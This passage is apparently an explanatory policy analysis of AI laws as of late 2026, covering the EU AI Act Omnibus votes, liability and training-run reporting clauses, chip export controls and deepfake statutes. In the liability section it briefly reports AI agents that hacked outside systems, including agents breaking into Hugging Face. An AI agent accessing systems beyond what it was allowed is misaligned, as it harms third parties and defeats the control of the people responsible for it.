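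How severe a provision is explains very little by itself about whether it held. The bans carry the largest fines, but most companies never planned to do what the bans prohibit, and legislators added to them.

Pressure from European manufacturers fits the changes to the text better than pressure from the United States. The Omnibus gave its clearest exemption to makers of machinery, an industry in which Europe is strong, and Linklaters describes the negotiations over industrial AI as an attempt to build on that strength. The rules for general-purpose models survived almost intact, even though most of the largest developers are American and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code for those models. American pressure may still have made the Commission more cautious about enforcement, which would be hard to see from outside.

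Duties already in force may also be harder to undo. By November 2025 developers had adapted to the rules for general-purpose models and many had signed the code, so a delay would have helped them less. This fits Patashnik's account of why reforms last, but being in force did not protect the staff-training duty.

The lack of standards best explains the new dates, and the cost to many businesses best explains the other changes. The two causes are hard to separate because the high-risk rules cover so much that they took longer to prepare. Hiring programs, exam software, toys and lifts need different technical guidance, and each of the 27 member states needs authorities able to check them. Five years after the member states first received a proposal to regulate uses of AI, the rules for general-purpose models were in force and most of the rules for high-risk uses were not. France, Germany and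 Italy had asked for nearly the opposite in 2023.

### What the 2024 majority predicted

In 2024, 85 percent of the members who voted supported the Act (HowTheyVote.eu, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The groups that supplied most of those votes also supplied most of the 2026 votes for the delay (HowTheyVote.eu, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

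| Group in Parliament | For the Act, 2024 | For the Omnibus, 2026 | Abstained, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 97% | 99% | 1% |
| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 99% | 88% | 9% |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 90% | 84% | 16% |
| Greens | 91% | 76% | 20% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (right) | 64% | 17% | 83% |
| Identity and Democracy in 2024, Patriots for Europe in 2026 (far right) | 77% | 26% | 66% |
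| The Left | 14% | 20% | 5% |

The first four groups cast 420 of the 523 votes for the Act, or 80 percent, and 373 of the 423 votes for the Omnibus, or 88 percent. A large majority for a law therefore doesn't reliably predict whether its supporters will keep to its timetable. Nor can the margin explain why the high-risk rules were delayed and the general-purpose rules were not, because both passed with the same 523 votes.

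The majority did affect who revised the Act. The 2024 elections moved Parliament to the right, but the centrist groups that had supported the law could still write its amendments. They kept the registration duty, refused to let the Commission choose the start date and left the rules for general-purpose models in place. If the law had passed narrowly in 2024, its opponents might have revised it.

Support for the revision itself shrank quickly. Parliament adopted its negotiating position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final deal in June received 146 fewer votes in favour but only 12 more against, because most of those who withdrew their support abstained. Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* that the Patriots refused to back the compromise and that the French members of Renew and the Socialists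 largely abstained. Some abstainers may have wanted the wider exemption for products that Parliament had sought in March, and others may have thought the deal weakened the Act too much, but the vote count does not separate the two groups.

The result only partly fits Maltzman and Shipan's research on Congress. The AI Act drew few opposing votes, which should have protected it, but it is also very long, and legislators amended it within two years. They may amend it again before December 2027 if the standards are not ready, although the Omnibus directs the Commission to have them in place in time to avoid another delay.

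## Liability and compute-reporting clauses traced from bill to bill

American legislators have been selective when reusing one another's bills. New York and Illinois copied the requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports in California's SB 53. But none of the three states kept the clauses in earlier measures that made developers liable for harm their models cause, or those that required companies to report very large amounts of computation to the government.

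Under fault-based liability, an injured person has to show that a company was careless, for instance that it skipped a test a reasonable developer would have run. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm from a defective or dangerous product even if it took every precaution.

Suppose a careful developer's model still has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. Under fault-based liability, the developer can expect to pay nothing because it was careful. Under strict liability, if courts would call the model defective, it would pay an average of $1 million a year, so it has a reason to look for safeguards beyond ordinary practice. But a company worth $200 million can't pay more than that, which cuts the average to $200,000. Liability therefore deters catastrophes less well than ordinary accidents, unless the company is very rich or the law makes it buy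 insurance.

### SB 1047's clauses on harm

SB 1047 first required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024 Wiener changed this to "reasonable care", the standard that courts already use in negligence cases. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek fines. If a developer skipped a safeguard but no one was hurt, the attorney general could have sought a fine only if the violation imminently threatened public safety, but could still have asked a court to order the developer to comply.

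Injured people could not have sued under the bill, but two of its clauses would have made it harder for developers to avoid paying. One would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability to its customers. The other would have let courts collect from affiliated companies if a developer had structured itself to limit its liability, which would have partly addressed the problem of the $200 million company.

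SB 53 dropped all of this. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois fine developers who violate them, but none gives people injured by a model a new right to sue.

Those people still have a remedy under state tort law, the general law of civil wrongs. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that tort law was flexible enough to cover AI, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ohm still urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. If a reporting clause fails, the government usually has no existing law to fall back on and gets no reports.

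### Europe's two liability proposals

On September 28, 2022, the European Commission proposed two laws on compensation. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, was fault-based. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. It would also have eased the hardest part of a claimant's case, which was tracing exactly how a company's breach of duty affected what the AI did. If the claimant proved that the company had broken a relevant duty and that this had probably affected what the AI did, the court would have presumed the causal link unless the company disproved it.

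The second proposal revised the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The revision extends the directive to software, including AI.

The European Parliament and the member states enacted the revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, and it applies to products sold from December 9, 2026. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it foresaw no agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October. Axel Voss, who led Parliament's work on the withdrawn proposal, objected.

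The stricter liability law, the revised Product Liability Directive, passed, while the milder AI Liability Directive failed. The revision updated a law that courts and insurers had used for nearly forty years, and it covered every kind of product. The AI Liability Directive would have added rules for one technology before most of the AI Act applied. Its critics could also argue that the product liability law already dealt with deaths, injuries and damaged property. But that law didn't cover some claims the withdrawn directive would have helped with, such as those of people unlawfully rejected by a hiring program.

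The revised directive sets no limit on damages, and it would cover a defective frontier model that killed a hundred people just as it covers a defective car. Europe has in this sense enacted strict liability for some AI catastrophes, though the directive doesn't mention catastrophic risk and hardly anyone debated it as an AI safety measure.

### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would treat AI systems as products. It would let individuals, groups of individuals, and federal and state attorneys general sue in federal court. A claimant could win by proving that careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product or a dangerous defect caused the harm. The first two grounds require proof of fault. Liability for a dangerous defect is strict and would apply even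 to a developer that had "exercised all possible care".

To prove careless design, a claimant would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is hard for someone who can't examine the model. The bill partly makes up for this by letting a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. The court would also have to treat as defective any system that broke a safety law meant to prevent that risk. Complying with safety laws would count in the developer's favour but would not settle the case.

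The bill has no compute threshold or revenue test, and it defines AI to include almost any software that uses an algorithm to make predictions or recommendations. Its definition of harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

It also reaches businesses that only use an AI system. They would not normally be liable, but they could have to pay in the developer's place if the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction. A clinic that bought software from a startup, for example, could become liable if the startup went bankrupt. In Colorado, duties on ordinary businesses that used AI had brought well-organised trade associations into the fight.

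The sponsors presented the bill mainly as protection for children. Durbin previewed it at a hearing where three parents described harm to their children from chatbots, according to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car. Twelve organisations endorsed the bill, including parents' groups, Encode, a small AI company and the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers. Trial lawyers earn money from a right to sue, so they would have a lasting reason to defend the law.

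The bill has nonetheless stayed in the Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. Only 2.5 percent of AI bills in Congress become law, so its failure to advance is weak evidence against its design or its coalition.

Hawley has since announced another bill, prompted by AI agents that hacked outside systems. Roll Call reported that it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal penalties for hacking to companies or users who deploy agents to commit crimes. Recklessness, which means ignoring a known serious risk, is harder to prove than carelessness, so Hawley's plan is more modest than the AI LEAD Act on this point. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill a week later. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties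 to sue developers. Hugging Face is one such third party, since it was not using OpenAI's product when OpenAI's agents broke in.

Other senators have worked on a duty of care that the commerce secretary would oversee, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

### The Illinois bill to shield developers

Illinois considered a bill that would instead have limited developers' liability. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 on February 4, 2026, according to the news site PPC Land. The bill would have exempted developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The exemption would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency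 reports (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

Oddly, the threshold would have let people sue a developer for negligence if its carelessness seriously injured 99 of them, but not if it injured 100, unless property damage or some other law gave them a different claim.

OpenAI supported the bill but explained its support in different ways. It first told Wired that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports a later statement to Fortune, in which the company stressed transparency and its work with legislators in California and New York, and said it hoped that state laws would shape a national one. The account in Fortune includes no defence of the shield. The two statements don't show whether OpenAI supported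 the bill mainly for its safety reports or mainly for the shield.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for developers whose models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Two law professors told Munis that SB 3444's liability shield set too low a standard. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

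Illinois enacted neither approach in its frontier law, SB 315, which passed in May with both companies' support. Private citizens can't sue under the law. The companies had disagreed publicly about who should pay for a catastrophe, and the bill left that question to the courts.

Both the Illinois bill and Hawley's plan would have held developers liable for recklessness. The Illinois bill would have made recklessness almost the only ground for suing after a catastrophe, so it would have taken claims away. Hawley, by contrast, presented his bill as a new way to hold companies responsible. Whether it added to people's rights would depend on whether Congress left state negligence claims in place. A federal liability law that displaced those claims could protect developers nearly as much as the Illinois bill would have.

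### The right to sue in California's chatbot law

SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, lets injured people sue. State Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat, wrote the bill. One of its best-known supporters was Megan Garcia, whose fourteen-year-old son killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot.

The law covers companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship, but not products such as customer-service bots. Operators must give the notice that a chatbot is artificial and follow a procedure for suicidal users. An operator that knows a user is a child must also remind the child to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal costs.

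If an operator broke one duty towards 10,000 users and each user suffered an injury that a court recognised, the operator would owe at least $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum for a single violation.

Liability under SB 243 is still much narrower than under the AI LEAD Act. A parent who sues under SB 243 has to show that the operator broke one of the listed duties and that an injury resulted. An operator that gives the notices and follows its procedure is unlikely to be liable under this law, although it may face an ordinary negligence suit.

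### Why liability passed for chatbots and not for catastrophes

Companion chatbots had identifiable victims whose parents could testify, but nobody can yet testify as the victim of an AI catastrophe. That fits the evidence that stories about a particular person persuade people better than general warnings do.

Pointing to victims was not enough to make a bill law, however. The AI LEAD Act is still in committee despite testimony from three parents. Newsom vetoed AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill, in the same month he signed SB 243, though both were about children. Unlike those two bills, SB 243 gave companies a short list of inexpensive steps that would keep them out of court.

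Legislators can write such a list for chatbots because the steps are simple. No such list exists for preventing a catastrophe, so a liability clause has to use either a general standard, such as reasonable care, or strict liability. A developer then can't know in advance what it will owe. Possible damages are also far larger, and a developer might accept a thousand lawsuits at $1,000 each more readily than one that could bankrupt it.

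Both cases involved rich, well-organised opponents, because large AI developers operate chatbots as well as training frontier models. The companies may have resisted the chatbot duties less because complying cost them little, or because none wanted to argue publicly with a bereaved parent. Both reasons probably mattered, but one enacted state law isn't enough evidence to tell how much.

Europe's revised Product Liability Directive is an awkward exception to this pattern. It imposes strict liability, with potentially huge damages and no list of steps for companies to follow, and it passed without a campaign by victims of AI. But its sponsors were updating protection that consumers already had, and software companies were asking for an exemption from a rule that had applied to carmakers for decades.

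### The 2023 order to report training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, created the first American duty to report large training runs. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report any model they were training or planned to train with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.

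The reports had to cover training plans, the security of the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. Companies also had to disclose the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to require these reports every quarter. It expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The order had lasted less than fifteen months, and in Epoch AI's records no released model had yet crossed its threshold.

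The 10^26 threshold outlasted the reporting duty it was written for. In SB 53 it determines which developers the law covers, but developers measure their own computation and do not have to tell the state when they start a large training run. New York's final law comes a little closer to that duty by requiring large developers to register with the state's AI office, which gives officials a list of companies but not of training runs.

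### Checks on the customers of computing clusters

SB 1047 would have required firms that rent out computing power to collect similar information. If a customer bought enough to train a model covered by the bill, the firm would have had to find out who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it planned to train such a model. The firm would also have had to keep records for seven years and be able to shut off the customer's rented computers promptly. Banks make comparable checks under "know your customer" rules against money laundering.

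Such checks can reveal a developer that doesn't report itself, but only if it rents its computers. The largest developers increasingly own or control their data centres, and a bill like this would do little to check on those that do. A determined customer might also split a training run between several providers so that no single purchase looked large enough.

SB 53 has no such clause. Wiener's first version, early in 2025, already lacked it, so opponents did not have to bargain it away. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed a similar federal rule, which would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. The department had not finished that rule either when Biden left office.

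### Europe's notification duty

The EU AI Act's reporting duty has lasted better. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model meets the threshold of 10^25 operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The second condition matters because a large run can be over quickly. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent of that peak, would finish a run of 5 × 10^25 operations in about 14.5 days.

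- The run passes 10^25 after 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days.
- The run ends after 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days.

The developer has budgeted for 5 × 10^25 operations, so it knows beforehand that the run will pass the threshold, and the two weeks begin as soon as it knows. If they began only when the run passed the threshold, the notice could arrive on the seventeenth day, after training had ended.

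A developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has reported, and can change the threshold without a new law. The duty to notify has applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not remove it.

The EU's notice covers less than the reports under Biden's order did. The order required companies to report continually on their plans, security and computing clusters, while the EU requires a notice for each model and gets further information through the AI Act's other duties. Both systems depend on companies reporting honestly.

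### Chip controls and the annual defence bill

Congress has taken more interest in the chips than in the training runs. It usually acts through the National Defense Authorization Act, the military policy law it has passed every year for more than half a century. Few members want to vote against the armed forces, so a measure that couldn't pass alone can become law as part of the act. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that the president is in a similar position, because Trump wants the defence money and will have to sign almost anything attached to it.

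The method failed in 2025, when Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, successfully lobbied with White House backing to remove the GAIN AI Act, another measure on chip exports. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, who championed the measure, later told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

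Supporters tried again in July 2026 with three measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By then the defence bill itself faced unusual opposition. The House passed it by 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), and Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier.

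In November, Huang resigned for a short time over a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. House Speaker Mike Johnson then said that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add the measures. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that Scott had not signalled support before. Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed and describes what the three measures would do:

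| Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment, and gives allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls |

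None of them was law on December 4, when Congress had yet to publish the final defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures under discussion would pass. He may be optimistic because his group campaigns on AI security, and he may not have taken Scott's decision into account because he gave the figure the same day.

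Negotiators have already softened the package. Companies would need American permission to service restricted chipmaking machines in China, whereas an earlier draft would have banned the work. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) finds similar weaknesses in the version of that bill a House committee approved in March. This version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require tracking, longer than the original bill did, and lets the department choose between several methods. If the department chooses inspections, they need only be "periodic", so a smuggler might have time to move chips before the inspectors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's wording supports the objection.

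These measures wouldn't replace Biden's reporting duty. A tracker can show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not what anyone is training on it. The tracking clause deals with chips sent abroad, so a company training a frontier model in Texas would have nothing new to report.

### Orders, statutes and EU regulations

| Clause | Legal form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
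| Reports of training runs above 10^26 | Executive order | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| Quarterly reports to the Commerce Department | Proposed federal rule | Never finished |
| Checks on cluster customers | California bill | Vetoed |
| Notification above 10^25 | EU regulation | In force since August 2025 |
| Right to sue over companion chatbots | California statute | In force since January 2026 |
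| AI Liability Directive | Proposed EU directive | Withdrawn |
| Strict liability for defective software | EU directive | Applies from December 9, 2026 |
| Chip tracking and export limits | Parts of a federal defence bill | Not yet enacted |

The order was the easiest to undo, since a new president needed only to sign another. The Commission would have to propose a change and get Parliament and the member states to agree before the EU's notification duty could be removed. An American statute falls between the two, because repeal needs both chambers and a signature, or enough votes to override a veto.

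In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule that closed a loophole in its AI chip export controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the Huang scandal. A rule like this is quick to make, and a later commerce secretary can replace it. A statute would be harder to reverse, but the ban in the AI Overwatch Act is temporary. If Trump signed the act in late December 2026, the ban's guaranteed 18 months would end in June 2028.

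Legal form doesn't fully explain why some clauses have lasted and others haven't. Presidents often use executive orders because Congress won't pass a law, so an order tends to start with less support than a statute. If Congress had enacted Biden's reporting duty by one vote in 2023, the next Congress might have repealed it. Colorado's first AI law was a statute, and the state legislature replaced it before it took effect.

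### Why these clauses fail

The burden on companies explains what happened to the liability clauses better than what happened to the reporting clauses. Legislators kept a right to sue where companies could easily avoid being sued, and dropped it where developers faced uncertain and possibly ruinous damages. Reporting costs much less. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford to file a quarterly form, and the Commerce Department's rule would have covered at most 15 companies. Reports on security and dangerous abilities are sensitive, though, and companies may have feared leaks or stricter rules.

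A few well-organised opponents can defeat a clause. The clearest case is Nvidia's removal of the GAIN AI Act, and later events offer a rough test of how much the company's influence mattered. A year later, Congress was considering related measures, and Nvidia had much less influence because both chambers were investigating Huang, its chief executive. The measures then got the approval they had lacked. But supporters had begun adding them to the defence bill in July, four months before the scandal, so Nvidia may already have been losing the argument. By December, according to Banks, Huang was telling senators that he supported such controls.

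The third possibility is that nobody notices the benefit. Parents can see what a suicide-prevention procedure is for, and trial lawyers gain from a right to sue. A report on a training run benefits a few officials directly and everyone else only if it helps to prevent a disaster. When Trump revoked Biden's order, no large group lost anything it could point to. This explains the end of the American reporting duty better than the other two reasons, but chip controls also lack a large group of visible beneficiaries. They do have powerful sponsors in both parties who see China as a threat, and they can be attached to a yearly bill.

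Europe's notification duty survived without that kind of public support. The Commission needs the notices to know which developers owe the Act's heavier duties, so legislators could not have removed the notices without weakening those duties. Biden's order called for reports but set no limits on the models reported. California also applies heavier duties to some developers, but they determine for themselves whether they qualify, so its law can operate, at least in principle, without anyone reporting a training run.

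## Deepfake laws in legislatures and in court

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings, now usually made with AI. Like companion chatbots, they have identifiable victims who can speak for a bill. A deepfake bill tends to deal with one subject and attract many kinds of supporters, so its sponsors use the narrow-scope and broad-coalition strategies at once. But only one of the three best-known deepfake bills in Congress has become law, and a federal judge has struck down two of California's laws on election deepfakes.

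### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, led the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or fake. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives the maximum sentence as two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Websites and apps that mainly host users' posts must also remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies.

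The Senate approved the TAKE IT DOWN Act unanimously in February 2025, and the House approved it by 409 to 2 in April. President Trump signed it on May 19, about a year after its sponsors first introduced it. More than 120 organisations supported it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. They included victims' groups, a police union, the US Chamber of Commerce, and Meta, Google, TikTok and X, which would have to remove the images. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, as did Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a boy at her school made deepfakes of her.

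Large platforms already had staff and software for handling complaints, so the new duty probably cost them little. Thirty states also had laws on sexual deepfakes by then, and companies often prefer one federal rule to many state ones.

The Senate's unanimity is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it may seem. The Senate can pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if no senator objects. Senator Cory Booker held up the TAKE IT DOWN Act in mid-2024 because he thought its wording was vague and its criminal penalties were too broad. He gave way after pressure from victims' families and a few modest changes, according to *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a critical post on Eric Goldman's blog.

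### The Act's critics and its first months

According to the same post, the House ignored objections from civil liberties groups and skipped any real markup, the committee stage at which members revise a bill's wording. Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech told Reason for its article *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* that the Act gives the government a tool for censoring lawful expression. A coalition of civil liberties and security groups warned that it would undermine encryption, presumably because a service can't find an image in messages it can't read.

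The risk of censorship arises because a platform that ignores a valid request can face a civil penalty of $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), while one that removes a lawful image in good faith is protected from being sued for it. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 5 percent chance of being valid, and that regulators would penalise every mistake. Leaving the image up would cost it an average of 0.05 × $53,088, or about $2,650, while removing it would cost almost nothing. Few posts are worth that much to a platform. In practice the risk is smaller, because the Act penalises only a failure to "reasonably comply".

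The Act's wording may also leave a gap. Its criminal part mentions both "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", but the removal duty mentions only the first. The Congressional Research Service notes that a court could therefore decide that platforms need not remove deepfakes. It also gives the counterargument that the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which seems the more natural reading. A proper markup might have settled the question. Wide agreement helped the bill pass quickly, but probably also meant that fewer people checked its wording.

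The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began enforcing the removal duty on May 19, 2026. It opened a website for complaints, and Newsroom America (2026) reported that the agency sent warning letters to a dozen websites. It does not appear to have sued any platform yet. If it treated each ignored request as a separate violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 requests could owe about $53 million, so the law's potential penalties are far larger than those of California's SB 53. The Justice Department has also acted against publishers, seizing web domains in June that carried fake nude images of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

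The Act took effect on schedule and is still in force. Officials have begun to use it, but its removal duty is only about six months old.

### The DEFIANCE Act

The DEFIANCE Act would let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue those responsible. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a guide to where members of Congress stand, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the image, requested and received it, or kept it intending to share it, if that person knew or recklessly ignored that the victim had not consented. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and a victim would have ten years to sue.

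The DEFIANCE Act places fewer demands on technology companies than the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, since it has no removal deadline and mainly targets the people who make and spread the images. A court might still have to decide whether a company "knowingly" makes an image that its chatbot produces at a user's request. The bill also has supporters that the TAKE IT DOWN Act lacked. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, praised the bill's careful limits in its *DEFIANCE Act Endorsement Letter* (2024) and argued that it was likely to survive a First Amendment challenge because it requires proof of what the defendant knew. By December 2024 the bill had 86 endorsements, including ones from Snap and a software trade association, according to SVPA's *DEFIANCE Act endorsements surge to 86 amidst industry letters to Congress* (2024).

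The Senate has passed it twice and the House has never voted on it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduce the bill |
| June 2024 | Senator Cynthia Lummis objects, which blocks it |
| July 2024 | The Senate passes it unanimously, but the House does not vote before that Congress ends |
| January 2026 | The Senate passes a new version unanimously |
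| November 17, 2026 | Paris Hilton, a target of many deepfakes, returns to the Capitol to ask for a House vote |

The Senate's 2026 vote followed an outcry over AI-generated images, Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call. Scandal helped speed up legislators in both Washington and the EU, which banned tools that make such images, but in Congress only the Senate acted.

The House version has nearly 60 co-sponsors from both parties. Its leading sponsors are Laurel Lee, a Republican, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a prominent Democrat who may run for president in 2028. Four people working closely on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back to deny Ocasio-Cortez a victory, according to Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026). These sources were anonymous and probably wanted the bill to pass. Ocasio-Cortez also blames hostility to her name,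 according to DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026). Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, called the bill a "very important piece of legislation" and said he was discussing it with Lee, but gave no date.

Republican leaders may instead dislike giving people a new right to sue, which has been hard to pass in other AI bills. That explanation is weaker here, because any Republican senator could have stopped the bill in January and none did. The two bills on sexual images also had different kinds of sponsor. Cruz belonged to the majority party, chaired a Senate committee and had the president's wife as an ally, while the DEFIANCE Act's best-known sponsors belong to the minority. A sponsor choosing allies may need to consider who would get the credit, as well as how many kinds of group have signed on.

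Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in January. The digital-rights group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal to voters, that supporters will have to start again if the House doesn't vote before its December break.

### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act would cover copies of a person's voice or appearance, whether or not they are sexual. It would give everyone, famous or not, a federal property right in their own voice and appearance. People and companies could be liable for making or distributing an unauthorised copy, as Donaldson (2026) explains in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*.

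Performers' unions, record companies and film studios have backed the NO FAKES Act, and OpenAI, IBM and YouTube endorsed earlier versions. Its lead sponsors are Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) lists about as many Republican co-sponsors as Democratic ones. The Senate Judiciary Committee voted unanimously on June 18, 2026, to send the bill to the full Senate, nearly two years after senators first introduced it. The House committee had not yet taken up its version, according to Tech Jack Solutions, so the bill was still several steps from becoming law.

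Some senators had concerns about the bill despite the unanimous vote. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Cruz and two other Republicans raised First Amendment concerns, while Alex Padilla, a Democrat, pointed to the duties the bill puts on platforms. The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a technology trade association, oppose it. Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* puts the maximum penalty at $750,000 and reports NetChoice's argument that the bill would give platforms a financial reason to remove lawful posts.

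Cruz had led the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which critics accused of the same fault, so his caution may come from the range of content this bill covers. Hardly anyone defends publishing a fake nude of a real person, but an imitation of a politician's voice may be fraud, satire or part of a documentary. A bill that covers all such imitations needs exceptions for the legitimate ones, and each exception gives film studios, broadcasters, platforms and civil liberties groups something to bargain over. The bill has a broad coalition, but its wider coverage also gives more people a reason to object.

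If the bill passes, it might last by Patashnik's test, because performers could sell licences to use their voices, and agents and record companies would build businesses on them. Few other AI bills would create such investments so directly.

### California's election laws

By 2025 more than two dozen states had laws on deepfakes in elections. Most either ban deceptive fakes of candidates shortly before a vote or require a label on them. Judges have been much more sceptical of these laws than legislators were, for two reasons.

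One reason is the First Amendment, which protects political speech especially strongly. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way available. Few laws pass this test, which is called strict scrutiny.

The other reason is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal law that prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. If a user uploads a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe, the mayor can sue the user but usually not the website. Section 230 preempts a state law that makes the website responsible for the video.

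California enacted two laws in 2024 that ran into these problems. Assembly Bill 2839 banned distributing deceptive election deepfakes in the 120 days before a vote and allowed satire only with a disclaimer in a prescribed format. Assembly Bill 2655 required large platforms to remove such content within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*.

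Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, challenged the ban in *Kohls v. Bonta*. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the ban, AB 2839, in October 2024, within weeks of its enactment. In August 2025 he ruled that it violated the First Amendment, writing that the problems deepfakes cause "cannot be quashed through censorship or legislative fiat", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also ruled against AB 2655 that month because of Section 230, and said that the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos".

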